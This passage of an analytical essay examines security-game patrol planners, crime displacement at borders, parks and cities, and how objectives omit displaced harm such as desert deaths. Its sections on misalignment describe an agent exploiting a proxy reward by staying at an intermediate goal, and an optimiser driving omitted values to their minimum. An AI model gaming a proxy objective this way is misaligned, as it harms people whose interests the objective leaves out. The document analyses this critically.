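The difference between property and violent crime is more informative, although it could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Blattman and colleagues suggest that thieves have a lasting motive, so a thief who sees a patrol goes elsewhere. Violence is often unplanned. The mayor's office estimated that 81 percent of Bogotá's murders in 2015 resulted from fights, and people who avoid a fight outside one bar are unlikely to look for one elsewhere.

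This is plausible, but the table is weak evidence that the patrols reduced violence overall. They prevented about 50 violent crimes on the chosen streets and may have added about as many nearby. Nearly all of the net fall in violence comes from a very small reduction on streets near those that received better services. That would be strange, because residents barely noticed the services even on the streets that received them. The reduction also disappears when the researchers model distance in other ways.

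Reported crime is an imperfect measure too. Excluding murder, residents said they had reported only about 27 percent of the crimes they had experienced. But the patrols don't seem to have changed the reporting rate, since people on patrolled streets were no more willing to report a crime than people elsewhere.

The researchers became more cautious as they revised the paper. The first draft, *Pushing Crime Around the Corner* (2017), reported that the effects on nearby streets outweighed the benefits on patrolled ones. The abstract of a later working-paper version says only that crime "appears to displace" in most cases, and that property crime seems to move most easily. The evidence supports little more than that, because the Bogotá data are still narrowly consistent with the average diffusion of benefits in earlier studies.

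### Checkpoints that stay put and checkpoints that move

Offenders can avoid a patrol only if they know where it is, so displacement also depends on how quickly they find out. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) tested whether drunk-driving checkpoints work better when they move around. The experiment took place in Rajasthan, India, where police had almost never checked for drunk drivers.

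The experiment covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. A lottery assigned some stations to keep their checkpoint at the best place, some to rotate it among all three on random days, and some to have none. The checkpoints ran from seven to ten at night, up to three times a week, for one to three months.

According to the 2024 version of the paper, accidents at night fell by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent across all stations with checkpoints, though its abstract gives these figures for rotating checkpoints alone. With rotating checkpoints, accidents fell by 35 percent and deaths by 36 percent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either.

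Banerjee and colleagues counted accidents across each station's whole area, so their count included crashes on back roads by drivers avoiding the police. Arrests would have been a much less informative measure. Rotating checkpoints caught only about 10 percent more drunk drivers a night than fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Drivers seem to have avoided fixed checkpoints by taking other roads. Officers at these checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers as the campaign went on, while catches at rotating checkpoints held steady. Total traffic past the checkpoints also fell, by far more than drunk drivers alone could explain. Some sober drivers may have avoided the checkpoints too, because of the delay or because they had no licence.

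The drivers did not simply switch to the second-best road, though. In the week after the campaign, every station in this final test held one checkpoint on the second-best road. Stations that had previously checked only the first road caught 32 percent fewer drunk drivers there than stations with no campaign, which looks like diffusion of benefits.

Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a bandit model, in which drivers try different roads partly to find out where the police are. (In the border simulations, the patrol explored instead.) According to the model, drivers initially expected that during a crackdown they would meet a checkpoint 14.5 percent of the time on the first road, about 12 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. Once they learned of the crackdown, they avoided the second road without testing it, but some tried the third and found it clear.

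If that is right, a researcher who checked only the second road would have reported a benefit and missed the displacement. The final checkpoints covered only the second road, so the evidence for a shift to the third road comes mostly from the model.

The researchers also used the model to look for better plans. With 20 checkpoints per station and drivers who had never seen a crackdown, the best plan lasted 100 days and put 12 of the checkpoints on the second and third roads. It cut drunk driving by an estimated 67 percent. If drivers already knew how the police operated, a 20-day burst with 90 percent of checkpoints on the main road did better, because even a small risk on the other roads kept drivers off them. The police have not tested either plan.

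### Fish under the counter

In Chile, vendors responded to inspections by changing how they sold illegal fish as well as when and where. The government bans sales of Pacific hake every September, when the fish breed, but many market stalls sell it anyway. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes an experiment run with the national fisheries agency during the 2015 ban. The experiment covered 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between markets on set days of the week.

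A lottery assigned 83 circuits to inspections. Inspectors visited 39 circuits at regular times and varied the day for the other 44. Some circuits had one visit a week and others had several. Vendors caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. Researchers checked for sales by sending people who posed as shoppers and asked for hake even when none was on display. These shoppers could tell whether a stall sold hake, but not how much.

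The shoppers found two common tricks. Some vendors hid the hake, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed it was frozen fish from August, before the ban, though many admitted to the shoppers that it was fresh. Inspectors were more lenient about frozen hake, even though selling it was also illegal.

Inspections alone cut the share of stalls with fresh hake on display by 17.8 percentage points. When hidden and "frozen" hake is included, the reduction is 13 points and no longer statistically significant. An agency that counted only the hake on display would overstate its success by about a third, because hake sold in other ways also depletes the stock.

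| Inspections | Change in stalls selling any hake |
|---|---|
| Regular schedule | −6.0 percentage points |
| Unpredictable schedule | −19.2 percentage points |
| Several visits a week | −7.0 percentage points |
| One visit a week | −16.2 percentage points |

Unpredictable inspections worked better than regularly scheduled ones, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.036). On a regular schedule, vendors could sell on the days and in the markets that inspectors did not visit.

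Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also argue that frequent inspections backfired because vendors learned how to evade them. In their model, a vendor earns *v* by selling hake and expects an inspection with probability *q*. Selling openly is worth *v* − *qF*, where *F* is the fine. Hiding the fish costs *c* and fools the inspector with probability *g*, so it is worth *v* − *q*(1 − *g*)*F* − *c*. The vendor prefers hiding to selling openly when *qgF* is greater than *c*.

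With a $200 fine and a 20 percent chance of inspection, for example, a trick that works half the time saves $20 on average, so it is worth using if it costs the vendor less than that in lost customers. Each visit makes the vendor expect more inspections, which discourages selling, but it also shows the vendor which tricks work. More visits can therefore increase sales for a while. The experiment supports this only weakly, since the difference between frequent and infrequent inspections could well be due to chance (*p* = 0.28).

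Some neighbourhoods also received letters, flyers and posters that asked people to respect the ban. Where this campaign was the only measure, it cut visible sales by 13.3 points and all sales by 13.1 points. Vendors had no reason to hide fish because customers had stopped wanting it, so the campaign reduced sales without changing how vendors sold. The government later expanded the campaign.

Both the checkpoint and the inspection experiments support the central idea of security games, that patrols should be hard to predict.

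### Two models that expect crime to move

Most of these studies measure displacement after the police have decided where to go. Espejo, L'Huillier and Weber (2015), in *A game-theoretical approach for policing decision support*, instead tried to predict it when planning patrols. In their game, the police face many offenders at once. The offenders respond to patrols as a single organised group in one version, and each acts independently and selfishly in the other.

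Displacement could depend heavily on whether offenders are organised or independent. An organised group can keep its members from competing for the same victims, while independent thieves may all head for the same street and leave little for each other. Espejo and colleagues found that their patrol plans did better than traditional strategies on simulated data. That result depends on how the simulated offenders choose where to go, so it is weak evidence about real offenders.

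Bandyopadhyay and colleagues consider only independent offenders, but their model is simple enough to solve by hand. Each area *k* has a fixed value of criminal opportunities, *v*ₖ, such as goods worth stealing. If *n*ₖ people offend there, they share that value, and they also share the attention of the police, *P*ₖ. An offender for whom being caught has a cost *c* therefore expects

(*v*ₖ − *cP*ₖ) / *n*ₖ.

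In the model, people can move freely between areas or choose not to offend. Those who mind arrest least go where policing is heaviest relative to criminal opportunities, those who mind it more go where it is lighter, and those who mind it most don't offend. The best way to use a fixed number of police is to make the ratio of police to criminal opportunities, *P*ₖ/*v*ₖ, the same in every area. An area with 60 percent of the opportunities should get 60 percent of the police.

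This can be very different from sending police where the most crime is. In the invented example below, there are 100 officers, and opportunities are worth 6,000 in area A and 4,000 in area B. The population is 1,000 people, whose losses if caught are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000.

| Officers in A | Officers in B | Offenders in A | Offenders in B | All offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
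| 80 | 20 | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| 30 | 70 | 160 | 40 | 200 |

In this model, moving 20 officers from B to A leaves the number of offenders in A unchanged. The extra officers make A riskier, but B becomes so crowded with new offenders that offenders in A would do no better by moving there.

Now suppose a commander assigns officers in proportion to last year's crime, and every offender commits the same number of crimes. This rule produces the best plan only if the police are already following that plan. After a year with 80 officers in A and 20 in B, for example, the crime counts are 60 and 140, so the commander sends 30 officers to A and 70 to B. The next year's counts are 160 and 40, so the commander returns to 80 and 20. The police alternate between these two plans forever, with twice as many offenders as necessary, and each year the latest figures seem to justify the change.

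Real offenders move more slowly than this, which would probably make the swings smaller. The police would also need to estimate the value of criminal opportunities without using crime records, perhaps from the number of shops and passers-by.

In this model, a planner does not have to compare harm in one area with harm in another, although that comparison matters in the rest of this subject. In the example, no plan can bring A below 60 offenders or B below 40, and the best plan reaches both minimums at once, so it is still the best plan if a crime in B does ten times as much harm as one in A. At the border, by contrast, moving people from one route to another can make one place better and another worse, so a planner has to compare the dangers. The same would probably be true in a city if moving between areas were costly, an extension that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues leave to later work.

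Neither model includes data on how many real offenders move. According to Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, Newball-Ramírez and others began to address this gap in 2024 by using experimental changes in police presence in Bogotá to estimate how policing in one place affects crime in others.

### When crime moves

Policing is more likely to move crime when offenders can easily go elsewhere. Drunk drivers in Rajasthan could avoid the police by taking a different road, whereas women selling sex in Jersey City had to find new clients on unfamiliar streets. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point out that most hot-spot studies are short, so they may miss offenders who take months to find a new location.

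Displacement also requires an alternative that is nearly as good for the offender. Fish vendors who were inspected on a regular schedule could sell their hake at another market on a different day, and a poacher can reset a snare a kilometre away. Drunk drivers could avoid a fixed checkpoint by taking another road, but a rotating checkpoint could be on any of the good roads, so their best alternatives were to stay sober or stay at home.

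People with a strong motive are more willing to put up with a worse alternative. That may be why theft seems to have moved more than violence did in Bogotá. It may also be why, after police closed the usual route through El Paso, migrants on long journeys kept trying to cross while many local residents gave up.

Organisation probably helps as well, because a group can share information about patrols and divide the work of finding new routes. Blattman and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Melissa Dell, who found that drug trafficking in Mexico moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. But traffickers also have an unusually strong motive, so it is hard to tell how much their organisation contributed. In Medellín, a Colombian city with highly organised gangs, a trial of extra patrols found fewer car thefts on the patrolled streets and on streets nearby.

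People who pay smugglers to take them across a border often meet all four conditions: they are already travelling, have other routes, badly want to arrive and have organised guides. The low average displacement in hot-spot studies is therefore a poor guide to what they will do when a patrol blocks their way.

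## Why displaced harm drops out of the objective

Planners have usually expected their opponents to respond to patrols. The table compares the main cases, including the US Border Patrol's 1994 plan, which was a written strategy rather than a security game. "No" means the published objective has no term for the harm. "Unknown" means the agency keeps the figures secret or nobody has published a result.

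| Case | Objective | Who set it | Data | Opponent's response | Harm elsewhere | Harm to the opponent | What evaluation measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR (airport) | Experts' payoffs for attacks on the airport | Airport security experts | Expert estimates, passenger numbers | Yes, between roads or terminals | No | Unknown | Finds at checkpoints, simulated scores |
| IRIS (flights) | Confidential risk score | Air Marshal Service | Ratings of flight attributes | Yes, between flights | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
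| PROTECT (ports) | Economic damage, injuries and deaths | Risk analysts under contract | Analysts' estimates | Yes, between targets in the port | No | Unknown | Patrol patterns, mock attackers' opinions, reports of illegal activity |
| TRUSTS (trains) | Ticket sales and fines | Designers | Ticket price, fine, riders' routes | Yes, buying a ticket or not | No | No | Captures per half hour |
| PAWS (parks, 2019) | Number of cells where rangers detect poaching | Designers | Ranger records | Partly, poachers can give up but not move | No | No | Poaching found in high-risk and low-risk cells |
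| Klíma models (border) | Apprehensions | Researchers | Simulated crossings | Yes, between zones | No | No | Share of simulated crossers caught |
| Carabineros (border) | Offenders' estimated gains | Designers, with amounts that Carabineros checked | Past arrests, public cost figures | Yes, between places and days | No | No | Solving speed; field results unknown |
| US Border Patrol, 1994 | Apprehension rate | Agency planners | Arrests, with no reliable count of people missed | Yes, in words | Shifts in traffic count as success | Only accidents in the main area, in some phases | Arrests by sector |

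None of the published objectives includes a penalty for harm outside the places it lists. Most of the "unknown" entries are for systems that agencies used in the field. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025), a collection of realistic test games, points out that outsiders can reconstruct such a system's maps and patrol routes but cannot get the values of its targets.

### Where an agency's map ends

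Airport police list targets at the airport, and park rangers list cells inside the park, so neither counts an attack that moves next door.

Two agencies that plan this way can make each other worse off. Suppose that a robbery does 20 of harm at either of two railway stations, each with its own police force. A patrol costs 10 and drives away one robber, who has an 80 percent chance of going to the other station. The first force gains 20 from its patrol, which looks well worth the cost, but the second force loses 16 on average. If the second force sends out a patrol for the same reason, each force gains 20, loses 16 and spends 10, leaving it 6 worse off on average than with no patrols, although each can truthfully report that it drove a robber away.

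An authority responsible for both stations would have a reason to count the harm at both. But agencies responsible for a large area sometimes count harm in only part of it, as the Border Patrol does when it counts deaths only inside a target zone. Researchers do this too. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) describes a patrol planner tested on records from Murchison Falls. To focus on high-risk areas, the researchers picked the 20 cells with the most recorded poaching each month and built a 20-cell map around each one. If a poacher moves a snare to a cell outside that map, the planner cannot count it.

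### What leaves a record

An agency records the time and place of each arrest, but it has no record of people who decide to stay home, and it records a death in the desert only if somebody finds the body. Suppose a patrol makes 50 arrests, deters 200 people from crossing and drives three people onto a route where they die, and searchers find one of the bodies. The agency's records will show 50 arrests and one death. They will omit the other two deaths and the patrol's main benefit, which is the 200 crossings it deterred.

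Designers who work from such records tend to reward what the records contain. For example, the Murchison Falls planner treats the illegal activity that rangers detected each month as the poachers' actual behaviour, so it does not count snares that nobody found.

Arrests are also usually a means to something else, such as less crime. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final one. The final goal brings a large reward, *M*, but commits the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state afterwards. If the written objective gives a reward of *M*/20 for each moment at the intermediate goal, the agent scores best by staying there and never reaching the final goal. A border planner who gets credit for every arrest has a similar reason not to deter people.

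### What happens to the opponent

Few people would object to leaving a terrorist's safety out of the defender's payoffs. Designers of later games for parks and borders kept the same structure, although their opponents included people hunting for food or looking for work. The Klíma and Carabineros papers discuss difficult terrain as a factor in where people cross. This suggests that the designers gave a crosser's death zero weight by default, without considering what the weight should be.

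GUARD shows how such defaults can spread. Krever and colleagues built it from public data so that researchers could test algorithms without needing an agency's secrets. For Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, they used 3,183 GPS positions from six elephants, grouped into ten clusters. Each cluster's score is its number of positions multiplied by 6/3,183, so a cluster with half of the positions is worth three elephants. For infrastructure in New York, the score is

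*W* × (log(*P* + 1))^α,

where *W* is a weight for the type of building and *P* is the number of people in the area. If α is 1, a place with 10,000 people scores only a third more than a place with 1,000.

The defender's payoff from an unguarded attack is minus the score. In the version with patrol schedules, a patrol reduces both players' payoffs to a fifth in the park and a third in the city, to match published figures on how often rangers catch poachers and how much policing reduces crime. Users can also subtract from the defender's payoff for each step of a patrol and add to the attacker's payoff for targets near an escape route. But the formulas have no term for injury to the attacker or for an attack on anything not on the list.

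These payoffs also make deterrence impossible. A fifth of a positive payoff is still positive, so an attacker who would get 0 for staying away always prefers to attack, however many patrols there are.

At least two papers from 2026 already use the Cameroon park. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* keeps the one-fifth rule and gives the attacker ten actions, one for each target. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi) uses a version with 23 targets, in which the rangers' main objective is minus the poacher's reward. Neither paper is about what rangers should value, so there was little reason to change the defaults. But someone who later adapts the code for a border would inherit them.

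Another recent test game rules out displacement. *VORTEX* (2025) uses a language model to adjust a planner's rewards to people's preferences, and one of its tests is a simulated park with 400 areas and enough rangers to patrol 100 of them each week. The reward is 0.9 for a secure area and 0.1 for one at risk. Each area changes state independently of the others, so a poacher whom rangers drive out of one area cannot move to another. A user could ask for more patrols where there are more animals, but no request could make the planner account for snares moving to other areas, because the simulation does not include that movement.

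### Mistaken and deliberate objectives

If officials never thought about deaths on other routes, leaving those deaths out of the payoffs is a mistake they would presumably want to correct. But if they know about the deaths and want the danger to deter people, the software does what they intend. Adding a penalty for deaths would then change the policy, and the argument for adding it would have to be about values.

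Officials may also believe that patrols save lives overall because most people will give up. Better evidence could settle this disagreement about the diversion share.

The earlier example of a thousand crossers shows how these positions differ. When half of the people who left the city route took the desert, the patrols reduced crossings by 300 and increased expected deaths by 0.54. An official who still wants the patrols must either think that preventing about 556 crossings is worth at least one death or dispute the figures.

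The 1994 plan is hard to classify. Its planners knew the risk to crossers and still treated hostile terrain as an advantage for enforcement, which is close to using danger as a deterrent. But they also wanted fewer accidents in the main area, and the Border Patrol later sent agents into the desert partly to save lives. This doesn't show that anyone wanted people to die, but after government auditors listed deaths among the possible measures of the strategy in 1997, it became harder to explain leaving them out as an oversight.

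### Optimising an incomplete objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove what happens in the long run when a machine's objective omits something its owner values. The owner cares about *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each. The features share a constraint, so once the machine reaches the limit, it can increase one only by reducing another. Each feature has a minimum value. The machine has a fixed objective that covers only some of the features and rises with each one it covers. It increases this objective as far as the constraint allows.

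If this process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. This is because if one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective, and get a higher score.

That might still leave the owner fairly well off. The main theorem therefore gives the conditions under which the owner's welfare eventually falls below any given level. At least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The set of possible states at least as good as any given level must also be closed and bounded, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns guarantee this under some further technical conditions.

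Suppose a patrol agency has 100 officer-hours a day and values arrests and rescues equally. The benefit of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. With 80 hours for arrests and 20 for rescues, the total benefit is 8.9 + 4.5 = 13.4. A planner that counts only arrests moves all 100 hours to arrests, and the total falls to 10.

Real border patrols fit some of these assumptions, including the trade-off between enforcement and safety that the proof depends on. Officer-hours are limited, and an hour spent searching for smugglers usually leaves one less for rescues. Relying on hostile terrain also strengthens enforcement but makes crossers less safe.

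But safety and enforcement don't always conflict. In the earlier two-zone example, a planner who wanted arrests kept people on the safer city route, so the score and the crossers' safety rose together. The theorem's constraint rules out such cases. Patrol planners also never optimise completely, because commanders override schedules and crews run late, and partial optimisation can be beneficial. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a system that recommends content to users, the owner's welfare rises at first and falls only later.

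The possible damage ranges from a late walk home to avoid a train fare to a death in the desert. The theorem also assumes that the owner values the omitted feature, so it doesn't apply to officials who actually give crossers' lives no weight. It is a good reason to look for omitted harm, especially at borders, but it doesn't prove that any system in the table caused such harm.

### Retraining on data that patrols have changed

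A planner who notices that crossers have moved will usually update the forecast with newer records. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study what happens when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a forecast of where crime will happen changes where police go, which may deter crime there. The idea is older than machine learning, and a later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), introduces it through 1950s results by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon.

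Let θ stand for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that appear once people have responded to that model. If ℓ measures the error on each observation *Z*, the model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

Retraining finds the settings that would have worked best on the data from the last model, puts them into use, collects new data and repeats. If retraining eventually returns the same settings, the model has reached a stable point. It is then the best model for the data it produces, but another model might produce better data.

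Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable point if people respond gradually enough and the error function is suitably smooth and curved. If people respond abruptly, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The attacker in a standard security game can switch targets just as abruptly. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction assumes a smooth response, whereas other approaches model what each person wants. An attacker who follows quantal response fits the smoothness assumption better than one who always picks the best target.

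Even when retraining works perfectly, harm can remain high. Suppose 1,000 people cross a border, where the risk of death is 1 in 10,000 near the city and 1 in 500 in the desert. The share who cross near the city falls linearly from 90 percent when no patrols are there to 40 percent when all of them are. The planner assumes people will cross where they crossed last time and divides patrol time in the same proportions.

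| Round | Forecast share near the city (and patrol time there) | Actual share near the city | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 45% | 67.5% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 67.5% | 56.3% | 0.93 |
| Stable point | 60% | 60% | 0.86 |

At the stable point the forecast is exactly right, so the planner has no reason to change anything when new records come in. But if every patrol were in the desert, 900 people would cross near the city and expected deaths would be 0.29, about a third of the number at the stable point. Expected deaths are also higher at the stable point than in the second round, when the forecast was off by more than 20 percentage points.

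*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that the stable point can be the worst point of all by the model's own measure of error, and by an arbitrarily large margin. In a version of their example, the loss is −θ*z* + θ²/2 and people respond so that *z* = 0.75θ. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ shrinks towards the stable point at 0. The loss after people respond is −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 when θ is 1 to its maximum, 0, at the stable point.

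A planner can avoid this problem by predicting the response. Perdomo and colleagues show that when people change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier, the model with the lowest performative risk is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Security games are therefore already designed to do better than simple retraining. Some forecasting models also include part of the response. Kong and colleagues, for example, use the previous month's patrols to help predict the current month's poaching in the Ugandan parks.

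But minimizing performative risk only minimizes whatever the designers chose to measure. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts the toss of a biased coin, and a more confident prediction makes the coin more biased. When μ = ε = 0.2 in their notation, the average squared error is 0.188 at the stable point and 0.183 at the optimum. The optimal model does better partly because it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Similarly, a border forecast could become more accurate if patrols pushed everyone onto one route, however dangerous that route was.

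A planner at a stable point may also stop learning. Bergerault and colleagues prove that even unlimited data on how an opponent responds to one fixed patrol plan may not be enough to choose a good plan, because opponents with different aims can respond to the fixed plan in the same way. Their algorithm varies the patrols to find out what the poacher wants. In the simulated Cameroon park, it roughly matched or beat every alternative they tested. Halving the guaranteed limit on its error takes about four times as many observations. Varying patrols harms no one in a simulation, but on a border, a patrol that tests where people will go next could send some of them into the desert.

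### What a stronger optimiser changes

A planner who predicts how people will respond to patrols can steer them more precisely, and whether this helps those people depends on the planner's objective. Suppose patrols close a city route to 1,000 people, who can instead cross through a suburb, hills or a desert. The police record half of the crossings made through the suburb, a fifth of those through the hills and a twentieth of those through the desert. The risk of death per crossing is 1 in 10,000 in the suburb, 1 in 2,000 in the hills and 1 in 500 in the desert.

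| Planner | Where people go | Recorded crossings | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot predict or steer them | Evenly across the three routes | 250 | 0.87 |
| Steers them to minimise recorded crossings | Desert | 50 | 2.00 |
| Steers them to maximise recorded crossings | Suburb | 500 | 0.10 |

Minimising recorded crossings is a realistic goal, since the Chilean government cites a fall in detected entries as evidence that its border decree works. The second planner scores five times better on this goal than the first, but more than twice as many people are likely to die. The third planner is just as skilled and saves lives, but only because the route with the most recorded crossings happens to be the safest. Neither the second nor the third planner gives weight to deaths, so greater skill increases whatever harm or benefit happens to accompany a better score.

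Recent patrol planners are getting better at prediction and optimisation. The Murchison Falls planner predicts how poachers will respond to patrols using a diffusion model, the kind of AI model behind many image generators. Its squared error is about 4 percent lower than that of a simple linear model. The larger gain comes from allowing for errors in the forecast, by choosing patrols that do well against the worst poacher behaviour within a set distance of it. This cuts the average gap between the planner's result and the best possible one by 62 to 74 percent, compared with a planner that treats the forecast as exact.

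That gap concerns only the utility the researchers wrote down, such as the number of animals in the park. If the utility leaves out animals beyond the park boundary, even a planner with no gap will ignore them.

Better prediction can also help a planner who counts displaced harm, because predicting what an opponent will do is separate from deciding which outcomes matter. After estimating what the simulated poacher wanted, Bergerault and colleagues gave the rangers ten new objectives and reused the same estimate for all of them. Those objectives differed only in which parts of the park had priority, but another could have included harm to the poacher.

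## Ways to count displaced harm when planning patrols

Adding displaced harm to a planner's objective takes only one extra term. The harder tasks are estimating the numbers that go into it and deciding who should set its weight.

### A price on deaths

In the earlier border example, 800 people cross near a city, where the risk of death is 1 in 10,000. Another 200 cross a desert, where it is 1 in 500, and 200 stay at home. Suppose the agency now has one new patrol to divide between the two routes. If the patrol spends all its time on one route, the number of people who choose that route for each person who stays at home falls to a tenth. With a share *c* of the patrol's time near the city, the logit divides the 1,200 people between the city, the desert and home in the proportions

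8 × 10^(−*c*) : 2 × 10^(−(1 − *c*)) : 2.

The planner chooses *c* to minimise

crossings + *w* × expected deaths,

where *w* is the number of extra crossings the planner would accept to prevent one death.

| Weight on a death (*w*) | Patrol's time near the city | People crossing | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patrol | – | 1,000 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 80% | 670 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 72% | 676 | 0.59 |
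| 500 | 49% | 741 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 31% | 819 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 11% | 915 | 0.16 |
| 3,000 | 0% | 965 | 0.14 |

A planner who ignores deaths cuts crossings by a third but raises expected deaths by nearly half. Giving deaths a small weight of 100 avoids a sixth of them and allows only about six more crossings. At higher weights, the plan allows more additional crossings for each death it prevents. Raising the weight from 1,000 to 2,000, for example, allows 96 more crossings and prevents only 0.07 deaths.

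The harm term has to cover every option, including staying at home. The table lists no risk for staying at home, but some people leave because home isn't safe. If staying at home carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, the 80 percent plan would keep 330 more people at home and so add 0.33 expected deaths. The term also omits any route that isn't on the planner's list, such as a crossing by sea.

### A ceiling on deaths

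Few officials would want to say publicly how many illegal crossings a life is worth, but they could set a limit on expected deaths and tell the planner to minimise crossings within it. If the limit is 0.48, the expected number of deaths before the patrol arrived, the patrol spends 63 percent of its time near the city and 693 people cross, only 22 more than when the planner ignores deaths.

The ceiling still implies a weight of about 225, since a planner using that weight would choose the same plan. But a minister can publicly defend the rule that patrols must not increase deaths, and outsiders can check whether the agency has complied.

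A ceiling also helps when nobody can work out how much weight a cost should get. In *Designing the Game to Play*, Shi, Tang and colleagues let a defender change the attacker's payoffs as well as the patrols, for example by setting higher fines for poaching in the core of a park. They limit the cost of these changes with a budget instead of subtracting it from the defender's score. They do this because a defender may pay for a change once and then face many attacks, so it is hard to say how much the cost should count against the result of each attack.

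Putting a weight on expected deaths and setting a ceiling on them lead to different plans when more people consider crossing. If their number doubles, a planner with a weight of 225 keeps the same plan, and expected deaths double to 0.96. A planner with a ceiling of 0.48 moves more of the patrol to the desert, leaving 33 percent of its time near the city. If the number of people grows more than 3.4 times, no division of the patrol can meet the ceiling, and the agency needs more patrols or another policy. With only a ceiling, a planner who is already below it has no reason to reduce expected deaths further, so it makes sense to combine the ceiling with a weight.

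A ceiling on deaths per crossing would be a poor substitute, because the planner could meet it by attracting more people to the safer city route. That would lower the average risk even if nobody in the desert were safer.

The payoff changes that Shi and colleagues study suggest another way to reduce deaths. In the logit, making a patrolled route less attractive can increase harm, but making home more attractive cannot, as long as home is safe. If *v*₀ is the value of staying at home and *q*₀ is the share of people who do, average harm *H* changes at the rate

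d*H*/d*v*₀ = −β*q*₀*H*,

which is never positive. People leave every route in the same proportion, so nobody moves to a more dangerous one. A job for a former poacher works this way. A patrol agency usually can't offer such alternatives itself, so a planner who considers only patrols will overlook them.

### Planning for an uncertain response

Prices and ceilings both depend on a forecast of how people will respond. When the forecast is doubtful, a planner can choose the patrol that would be least regrettable if the forecast turned out to be wrong. Let *r*(π, *z*) be the result of patrol plan π when the unknown facts about the opponent are *z*, and let π*(*z*) be the best plan for those facts. The regret is

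regret(π, *z*) = *r*(π*(*z*), *z*) − *r*(π, *z*).

Regret measures how much better the planner could have done by knowing *z*. Minimax regret means choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case regret across the values of *z* that seem possible.

Suppose the border planner puts a weight of 500 on a death but doesn't know whether patrols will keep anyone at home. Either the model above is right, or all 1,000 people who were already crossing will still cross, whatever the patrols do. The table compares the regret of four plans, measured in crossings.

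| Patrol's time near the city | Regret if some people stay at home | Regret if nobody does | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 111 | 452 | 452 |
| 49% | 0 | 157 | 157 |
| 25% | 40 | 46 | 46 |
| 0% | 124 | 0 | 124 |

The 25 percent plan is nearly the best in both cases. If the planner gives deaths no weight, every plan has zero regret when nobody stays at home, because 1,000 people cross under all of them. The planner therefore chooses the 80 percent plan, which is best in the other case. But if nobody stays at home, that plan causes 1.05 expected deaths, compared with 0.15 if the whole patrol is in the desert.

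In their 2021 paper on Queen Elizabeth National Park, Xu and colleagues apply minimax regret to a much larger problem, with 25 to 100 cells and patrols over several periods. Their objective is the number of animals left at the end. They treat planning as a game between the rangers, who want low regret, and "nature", which picks the facts about poachers that maximize that regret.

Their algorithm, MIRROR, starts with a few simple patrol plans and one guess about the poachers. In each round, it finds the best mix of its plans against the worst mix of its guesses. It then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a new plan that does well against those guesses. It also searches for a new guess that makes the current mix of plans look as bad as possible, and trains a rival plan to show how much better the rangers could have done. It adds the new plans and guess to its lists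 and repeats the process until further additions make little difference, though in practice the researchers stop after ten rounds.

MIRROR had lower maximum regret than four other methods in every simulated setting. One of these used the middle of each uncertain range, and another chose the plan with the best worst-case result. MIRROR's advantage grew when the rangers had to plan further ahead. The researchers prove that it gets close to the best possible plan, but the proof assumes that each training step finds the best response, which reinforcement learning can't guarantee. To allow for this, they also train plans on slightly altered guesses. They calculate regret by comparing each plan with the best one their methods found, so the true regret could be higher. Nobody seems to have tested MIRROR in the field.

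The method protects rangers only against uncertainty included in the model. In the simulations, only each cell's attractiveness to poachers is uncertain. The strengths of deterrence and displacement are fixed in each run, although the Ugandan evidence for displacement is weak. A planner could use a range for those strengths too, but MIRROR would still not count what its objective leaves out, such as snares outside the park.

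### Several agencies and one opponent

Harm that crosses an agency's boundary needs a model with more than one agency. A patrol's simplest effects on neighbouring targets are helpful, as when an officer guarding one building can also see and reach others nearby. *Security Games with Protection Externalities* (Gan, An and Vorobeychik, 2015) shows that including this extra protection makes finding the best plan NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. The standard game, by contrast, has fast methods. The paper's algorithm still solved cases of realistic size.

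Patrols can also push an attacker towards somebody else's target. In *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015), each defender has one target worth *v*, and protecting it full time costs *c*. The attacker hits the target with the least coverage, so each defender wants slightly more coverage than the others. When *v* is at least *c*, the only stable outcome is for every defender to protect their target all the time.

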